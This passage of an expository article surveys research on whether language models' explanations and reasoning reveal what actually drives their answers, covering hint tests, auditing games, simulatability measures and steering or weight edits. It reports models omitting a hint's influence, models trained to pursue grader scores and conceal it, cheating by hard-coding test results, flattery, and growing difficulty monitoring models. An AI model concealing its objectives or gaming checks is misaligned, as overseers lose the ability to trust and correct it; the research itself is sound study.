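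Some of the switches may also have been accidents. Young ran each question once per condition, at temperature zero, and an answer can change between such runs for reasons unrelated to the hint. One of the six hints only moved the target answer to position (A), and 186 of its 5,976 runs switched to the target. If all 186 were accidents, the same number would make up more than a quarter of the 650 switches that followed the claim about an earlier conversation. In those cases the models would have had no influence from the hint to acknowledge, and the low acknowledgement rate for that hint (35.5%) would be partly an artefact. Repeating each question many times with and without the hint would settle this.

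Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, which overstates the evidence, because the prompt told the models to select one answer and a short reply to a multiple-choice question has little room for reasons. Whatever the cause, a user who reads only the final answer would miss this information.

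### What the written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still help produce the hinted answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning that a hint had influenced without being mentioned, and added it one sentence at a time after the same question without the hint. The more of the reasoning was added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Hinted models also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. The paper calls this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions about which fact to recall or whether to go back. A reader can't tell from the written steps why the model took those steps and not others.

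In another experiment, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed the cause in a model's reasoning by inserting an instruction to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. The instruction came with a justification that was either outrageous (hatred of humans) or mild (pseudo-scientists had misused Einstein's name). As the title indicates, the inserted instructions changed the answers, and the models didn't disclose the instructions. The explanation a model gives a user may therefore omit a cause that appears in its written reasoning.

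Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests, like other tests based on misleading a model, lose their signal as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. This was not yet a problem for Young's open-weight models. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer ones, followed the hints most often, in 44.6% of runs.

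The best evidence on the most capable closed models comes from other study designs. When Anthropic edited the evidence that Claude Mythos 5 received, the model's stated belief about its target changed a great deal, but its rate of harmful action hardly changed. Future models may also produce less written reasoning to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that oversight is getting harder. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that the hardest maths problems a tested model could solve without written working went from those that take a strong student about six minutes to those that take about 40.

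### An addition sum

In a hint experiment, researchers know the cause because they put it there, but in Anthropic's best-known example of a model misdescribing its own work, they had to infer it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and reports what looked like two pathways working side by side. One estimated the sum, and the other computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

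Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted this. The model has read many descriptions of how people add, and it gave the standard one.

But the two pathways are themselves an interpretation. The researchers inferred them from a substitute network that only approximates the original, and, as with the XOR network, more than one account may fit the same evidence. The example therefore compares the model's explanation with the researchers' explanation, not with a known cause. The researchers' explanation is better supported because it rests on measurements of the model's activity, while the model's own description could have come from a textbook. The example is still weaker evidence than a hint test, because nobody can remove the pathways from the prompt, as they could a hint, and see whether the answer changes.

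### Auditing games

Experimenters can also set up an auditing game, in which they train a habit into a model and challenge others to find it. They can be more certain of this habit than of the pathways in the addition example, because they can compare the model with one that never had the training. In Marks and colleagues' *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the model had learned to pursue high scores from the program that grades a model's answers, and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this habit. Some of their evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, but four teams are too few to show which tools helped them succeed, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

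In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved that problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. For each habit, they trained one version on example conversations and another on invented documents that describe the model as having the habit. They then trained separate copies of each version not to confess, using two different methods, which gave 56 models.

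The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target model at length and then made ten guesses about its habit. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This rule is generous, because listing common faults will sometimes produce a match by luck. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format, and it did not use the target's internals.

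Interpretability tools did less well. On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, an interpretability tool raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which steered the model's activity towards honesty, cut overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on those.

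In some cases an interpretability tool did help. One model criticised proposed laws on AI but otherwise behaved normally. On one version of this model, the agent found the habit in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about regulation suggested what to ask. It found the habit in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But with two of the tools that only generate text it found the habit in 15, so access to the internals wasn't necessary even here.

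Part of the difficulty comes from the agent. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such clues. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available, so the success rates are better evidence of how the tools rank than of the best an auditor could do.

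### Whether planted habits are easier to find

An auditing game is a useful test only if finding a planted habit resembles finding a natural one. There is good reason to doubt this, because narrow training on one habit often leaves traces in the model's activity even when the conversation is about something else. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator can list the concepts active at the start of the model's reply and pick out one that appears nowhere in the prompt. The shop's wrong refund would offer no such clue, because its cause, the old policy page, is in the prompt, so activity related to refund policies would look normal. The investigator needs to learn that the page produced the error, and a list of active concepts doesn't show this. This may be why the same kinds of tools gave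 Karvonen and colleagues no help with natural behaviours.

The way a habit is trained into a model also affects how easily tools can find it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. Those models differed in how strongly they showed their habits, which could explain part of the gap. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training until nearly all the versions showed it at about the same rate.

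The tools still found the habit far more easily in some versions than in others, and no ranking of the methods held across habits, tools and models. Habits were fairly consistently hard to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's ordinary post-training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit would arise in a commercial model than adding them afterwards. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run, although the researchers checked this for only one habit.

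Habits that passed from one model to another were even harder to identify. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the answers of models that already had a habit. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts on the new models, compared with 41.1% on the originals, though both groups showed it about equally often. The researchers suggest that the artificial style of the original training data leaves traces that make a habit easy to spot, and that the new models don't pick up these traces because they learn from ordinary-looking answers. If so, some of the success in earlier auditing games came from detecting unusual training data rather than from understanding the habit.

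Natural habits aren't always harder to find. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers were obvious to anyone who counted words. Results from the billion-parameter models may also not apply to large ones, and none of the three habits was something a model would have a reason to hide. But an engineer can't assume that a tool will have the same success rate on a real fault as it had on one set of planted habits.

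The tools also worked best when they could compare the altered model with the original. The shop's supplier could make that comparison if an update had introduced the refund error and the previous checkpoint still existed. If the error had developed gradually during pretraining, there would be no clean version to compare against.

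## Explanations tested by predicting the model's answers

An engineer who has planted a cause in a model knows what a correct explanation must contain. Nobody planted the cause of the shop's wrong refund, so the engineer has no known cause to check an explanation against. The engineer can instead test whether the explanation helps people predict the chatbot's answers. If the outdated policy page really explains the error, a colleague who knows this should predict what the chatbot will tell the next customer more accurately than one who doesn't.

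### With and without the explanation

An explanation has simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the model will do. In a counterfactual test of simulatability, the observer sees an input and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed input. The observer does this with and without the explanation, and the explanation's score is the improvement in accuracy. Without that comparison, the explanation would get credit for predictions that the observer could have made from common sense.

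Hase and Bansal made this comparison with human observers in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). For language models, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) required that an explanation apply to inputs other than the one it was written for (generality) and that the predictions people draw from it be right (precision). Observers can answer that the explanation gives them no basis for a prediction. The explanation "The chatbot misquotes refunds on red coats bought in January" could be perfectly precise but would help people predict the chatbot's answers for very few orders.

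An explanation can be useful even if the rule it describes is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes simulatability as a goal for training, gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". No developer would want that rule, but someone who knows it can predict when the model will refuse too much or too little.

A raw improvement is hard to compare between studies, because an observer who is already right 95% of the time has little left to gain. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest possible improvement:

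normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 0.30. A perfect explanation scores 1, a useless one scores 0, and a misleading one scores below 0. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also scores 0.30, although the explanation corrects only a third as many predictions.

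### Judgements about patients and employees

Mayne and colleagues measured the normalised gain for the written explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 1,000 pairs of questions with two possible answers from each of seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

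In a typical question, the model reads a short description of a patient and predicts whether the patient has heart disease. The paired question describes another patient in the dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. An older method, which edits one feature at a time, produced a patient aged 30 to 39 who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

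Five language models served as observers, and on average every model's explanations helped them predict its answers. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or normalised gains of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend with size, and a version of Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters had the highest score.

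The test measures how well observers predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones, so explanations can score well even if the model often errs. Qwen 3 32B averaged only 55% accuracy on the six datasets that have correct answers, yet its explanations had a normalised gain of 36%.

The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. Across all the models, it was 43% on diabetes and only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of several smaller models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on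 this dilemma.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were followed by wrong predictions from all five observers. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little too strong because they include cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway. In the income questions, these failures were more common when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. This suggests that the failures arose more often because the models described poorly how they weighed relevant facts than because they concealed a prejudice.

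Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models the same questions many times and imagined an observer who always knew the most likely answer. That observer would have had a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The real explanations gave a gain of about 35% for each model.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet 4.5's cited salary, position, age and education. The two models disagreed on the paired question, which described an employee with longer service and more education.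 All five observers predicted a model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

Few cases were that clear. The average normalised gain from models' own explanations was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than from borrowed ones, depending on the model family, so the borrowed explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that outsiders can't get. Their comparison doesn't establish that much, because each borrowed explanation came from a model that was explaining its own identical answer and had never studied the model the observers were trying to predict. An outsider who had watched that model answer thousands of questions might have explained its answers just as well.

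### Surprising answers in real conversations

The shop's problem is much less tidy than a list of a dozen features, because the cause could be anywhere in a long conversation. Karvonen and colleagues developed CHIVE, an automated procedure that finds and investigates surprising behaviour in this kind of text.

The procedure collects 30 responses from the model under study to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the responses and picks out behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs at least 30% of the time. For each case it writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the response misstate a number?", which another model can answer for each response to count how often the behaviour occurs. The question stays the same throughout the investigation.

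Next, Claude Opus 4.6 proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and comparing the rates, usually 10 to 15 times per case. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the procedure discards low-scoring cases. One investigation costs about two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script takes two numbers, multiplies a random fraction by the first, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake.

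The script called the two numbers "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Changing only one name prevented most of the errors. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the two numbers do lowered the rate only to 73%. Gemma was apparently relying on what the pair of names suggested, even though it had worked through the arithmetic correctly.

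Written reasoning can miss such causes. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly overlooked the effect of position when they explained their choice of stockings.

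Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete. They used these effects to write claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible because each was an idea the investigator had thought worth testing.

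### What the model's internal activity added

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. Two, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle, had helped in some auditing games. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, produces a written description of the activity at a chosen token. An AI agent read each conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true, from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one tool.

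The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
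| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also did not help Claude Opus 4.8 with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Using a tool more often made no difference, and neither did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings.

The agents did pay attention to the tools. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The behaviour disappeared when the investigator changed the default. The natural-language autoencoder described activity related to famous streamers, such as xQc. The agent had leaned towards the right answer without the autoencoder, but with it concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous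 name and that the default didn't matter.

This case shows what the outputs usually lacked. They almost always described the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three, or 0.6%. Checking every token, not only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues were common, but they mostly repeated what a careful reader could see in the conversation.

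The tools generally made the agent more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

It isn't clear whether better tools could find the missing connection. A model's activity may not show which part of the input caused an answer, in which case researchers would have to study the weights or circuits. Or the activity may contain this information, but current tools don't extract it. The agents also weren't allowed to change anything inside the model, because doing so could have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

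For some behaviours, choosing between possible causes seems harder than thinking of them, and the claims test that choice. Defenders of these tools often say that their main use is to suggest ideas, which people can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without the cause, and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case, though four cases is a small sample.

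### Training a model to predict itself

Models can also be trained on the same experiments. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own past conversations, described an edit, and trained them to answer yes or no when asked if the edit would change their behaviour. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 such examples. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, was trained on about 40,000 examples that it had produced by investigating itself, so it wasn't simply copying a stronger investigator.

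Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in new conversations, including simulated ones from an automated safety test that they hadn't trained on. Their scores were within 0.03 of the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the same conversations but had no special training.

The training also carried over to hint experiments, though unevenly. Before it, Qwen3-8B nearly always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. Afterwards, when the hint was a user's opinion about who had behaved badly in a dispute, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of cases where it hadn't. On exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so false alarms were still common. By contrast, even after training, Qwen3.5-397B recognised the influence of a user's opinion in only 11% of the cases where there was one.

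Karvonen and colleagues then tested for privileged access more strictly than Mayne and colleagues had. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and did the same with examples of Llama's behaviour. If a model could draw on information about itself that the other lacked, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Neither model had this advantage. Another team did find an advantage with the same two models in a simpler hint experiment, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why.

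A yes-or-no prediction requires someone to propose the edit first. An explanation in the model's own words could point to a cause nobody had considered, so the researchers also trained models to write such explanations, along with the experiments that would support them. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help observers predict the effects of edits. After training, they helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because they described specific experiments with confidence and were often wrong.

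Another way to get a testable explanation is to prompt a model for a small edit to its input that would reverse its answer. An engineer can check the edit immediately by running the model on the edited input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are much better at proposing such edits, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. But success doesn't prove that the model can identify what led to its original answer. Changing "excellent" to "dreadful" in a film review would reverse almost any model's verdict, even if the model had based its original verdict on something else.

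### People gain confidence more than accuracy

Most of these observers were language models, which are cheaper than people. Hong and Roth used both models and people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. A typical change to a question turned "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

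With GPT-4's explanations, people's accuracy at predicting its answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4% over about 700 predictions, a difference small enough to be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants dropped a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

The model observers appeared to benefit far more. Across explanations from three models, a weaker observer gained about 31 points on average and a stronger one about 15. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the weaker observer started out worse than chance on one kind of question, with only 40.5% right before it saw any explanations. The observers could decline to guess, so explanations may have raised their scores partly by making them more willing to answer. The model observer was also a poor substitute for a person, agreeing with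 people only about 60% of the time on the questions both had seen.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues described another problem with model observers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They asked language models to predict how a small classifier would sort texts, such as short biographies by the subject's profession. Half of the test examples were ones the classifier had got wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct category would have scored 50%. With only the category names and no explanation, the observers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

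Adding explanations changed few of the observers' predictions. Two sets of explanations for a classifier that separates dentists, physicians and surgeons got the same score, even though one linked dentists to dentistry and teeth and the other linked them to academic terms that counted against the right answer. Poché and colleagues suspect that the observers mostly solved the task themselves and largely ignored the explanations.

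Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. With these labels, an explanation that only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" beat every real method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including this explanation as a check, along with harder tasks, several observers and more examples of the model's mistakes. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

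### Reasons, sentences and single words

The form of an explanation can matter as much as its source. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared feature attributions with reasons that models wrote themselves. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short encyclopedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many more answers it predicted exactly after reading each kind of explanation.

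| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence, from an attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word, from an attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A fluent rewrite was much less useful than a plain template that quoted the most important sentence, so choosing the explanation that read best would have been a mistake.

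Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, not about Llama. In one example, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one, and the reasoning included this fact. That helped GPT-5 mini predict that the model would find no answer to a question about when the Eastern office was founded, but it would have helped predict the answer of any model that read carefully.

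This may also be why Mayne and colleagues found the reverse. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the reasoning, which was about five times as long. The observers already had every fact about the patient and needed to know which ones influenced the model's answer. A short explanation that names two or three features is more useful for this than long reasoning.

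### Why the results disagree

The two studies used different tasks, which accounts for much of the difference between Mayne and colleagues' positive results and Karvonen and colleagues' negative ones. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a patient description has about a dozen features, all plausible reasons for a diagnosis, and the changed input alters one or two. An explanation that lists the features the model relied on will usually cover the change. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour that had surprised a capable reader. It was caused by details that few people would list as reasons, such as the names of two inputs. Even Mayne and colleagues got weak results on moral dilemmas, where models' stated principles often failed to match their choices.

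The explanations also differed in what they described. A model's written reasons are at least an attempt to explain what led to its answer, while the tools that read internal activity describe what the model is representing at a given moment.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer's ability. In Mayne and colleagues' data, explanations improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. The normalised gains are about 34% and 23%, so Gemini's smaller gain isn't only due to having less room to improve. Weaker observers often expected the model to change its answer when it didn't, and explanations roughly halved that error. Stronger observers make this mistake less often even without explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted correctly about 73% of the time from the conversation alone, so to help it, an explanation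 had to contain something that a careful reader would miss.

The shop's engineer should therefore test an explanation on the people who will use it. A new support worker might predict the chatbot's answers about refunds better after reading that its answers depend on whether the goods have been opened. The engineer already knows this after studying the conversations for a month, so reading it would not improve the engineer's own predictions.

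### Why not run the changed input?

A weakness of all these experiments is that anyone with access to the model can run the changed inputs instead of predicting the answers. The researchers themselves had to run them to mark the predictions. An engineer who wants to know what the chatbot would say about an unopened coat can ask it, preferably many times. Karvonen and colleagues concede that doing well on their test has no practical value in itself.

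But a run tests only one input, and the shop has too many kinds of order to test them all. Suppose orders vary in ten ways with two options each, such as opened or unopened and sale or full price. That gives 1,024 kinds of order, and running 1,000 test chats for each would take about a million chats. If the old policy page explains the error, the error should appear only for opened goods in sale orders, which make up a quarter of the kinds. The engineer can test a few kinds inside that group and a few outside it. If the errors fall where the explanation predicts, the engineer has good reason to trust it for the untested kinds.

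Prediction is also necessary when the model is unavailable. The supplier may have withdrawn January's version, or an outside auditor may have the records but no access to the model.

The hardest cases are those in which no edit to the prompt changes only the factor being tested. For example, developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, even if its written reasoning never mentions a test. An engineer can make the prompt more realistic, but this changes many other things at once, and the model may still recognise the test. Companies already investigate such questions with tools that read the model's internal activity, but they have no independent way to check the answers.

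Karvonen and colleagues defend their test as a stand-in for these cases. They argue that if a tool can't identify a cause when researchers can check the answer, it deserves less trust when they can't. The argument holds to the extent that the two kinds of case are alike, but a tool might be poor at tracing an error to a word in the prompt and still be good at detecting that a model suspects a test. The experiments also covered only behaviour that a model showed at least 30% of the time, which would have excluded the shop's wrong refund, at 8%.

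## Explanations used to change behaviour

An engineer can also act on an explanation they believe. Editing the prompt, as Anthropic did when it removed system instructions line by line, tests causes in the text. But if a colleague looks inside the shop's model and reports that one component copies the refund figure from the old policy page into the answer, the engineer has to change that component to test the claim.

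This is a stricter test than prediction because the claim implies several results at once. If the colleague is right, disabling the component should make the wrong refund less common by roughly the expected amount, and the chatbot should still answer questions about delivery times as before.

### Four ways to intervene

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activity. Components such as attention heads read these numbers and add to them.

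Ablation removes one component's contribution. The engineer replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many other chats, and runs the rest of the network as usual. If wrong refunds fall from 8% to 1%, most of the errors depended on that component. The average is often safer because later layers may never receive zeros in normal use, and the unfamiliar input could itself cause errors.

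Activation patching takes three runs. The engineer runs the chat with the old policy page, then runs it with harmless text of equal length instead and saves the activity. In the third run the page is back, but the engineer overwrites the activity at one place with the saved values. Suppose the probability of "120" is 8% with the page, 0.5% without it and 2% after the patch. The share of the page's effect that passes through that place is then:

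(8 − 2) / (8 − 0.5) = 80%

Steering adds something to the activity instead of replacing it:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activity for one token at one layer, v is a vector of the same length, and α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to average the activity over examples that show a behaviour, do the same for examples that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), and steering h = (1, 4) with α = 0.5 gives (2, 4). A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Someone with a sparse autoencoder can use the direction of one of its features as v, or hold that feature at a fixed level.

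All of these changes last only while someone applies them during inference. Weight editing changes the stored model. ROME, a well-known method, alters one weight matrix W by adding a term built from two vectors, a and b. For any input x, the new output is:

W'x = Wx + a(b · x)

The number b · x is large for some inputs and close to zero for others. ROME sets b so that b · x is large for the subject of one fact, such as the Space Needle, and sets a so that the model gives the new answer.

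### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the best place to edit a fact in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, is not necessarily where the model stores it.

The researchers located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" cut this to 0.1%. They then copied activity from the undisturbed run back in, a few layers at a time, to see which layers carried enough information to restore the answer.

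Next they used ROME to write false answers into the model, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They did this for 652 facts at each of nine layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the tracing result, and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

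Those two percentages overstate the case. On average, the edits achieved over 96% of the largest possible change at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

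Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and a change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, if a refund figure passes through five programs on its way to a customer, an engineer could overwrite it in any of them, regardless of which one calculated it. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact when it runs normally, but not where a change will work best. The experiments covered simple English facts in two fairly small models. Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals something about how models recall facts.

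In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked what a successful edit shows about where a behaviour is located in a model. Earlier researchers had made a model called Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads whose activity best allowed a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch steered 16 random heads in the same way, it worked much less well, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

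Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. For five of these, editing that one head worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and the classifier had not done well on any of the five. If editing any one of several unrelated heads gives full control, then control through one head is little evidence that truthfulness is located there.

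### Steering compared with a plain instruction

An engineer choosing a repair would also want to know whether a simpler method works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The goal was to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. The study used 500 concepts for each layer tested, all from a published list of sparse autoencoder features.

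A language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an answer that praises the bridge but ignores the question gets a zero. In a separate test, the methods had to detect whether a text contained the concept. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

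| Method | Detecting the concept (0 to 1) | Producing it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning of the activity) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

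Prompting outperformed the steering methods on both models. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while none of the steering methods gained much.

The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any other method, but adding its direction to the model's activity hardly produced them, so a direction that is useful for detecting a concept may not make the model express it.

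*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) attributes the result for sparse autoencoders partly to bad labels. A language model had written the feature descriptions in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. With labels from several of the sites, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

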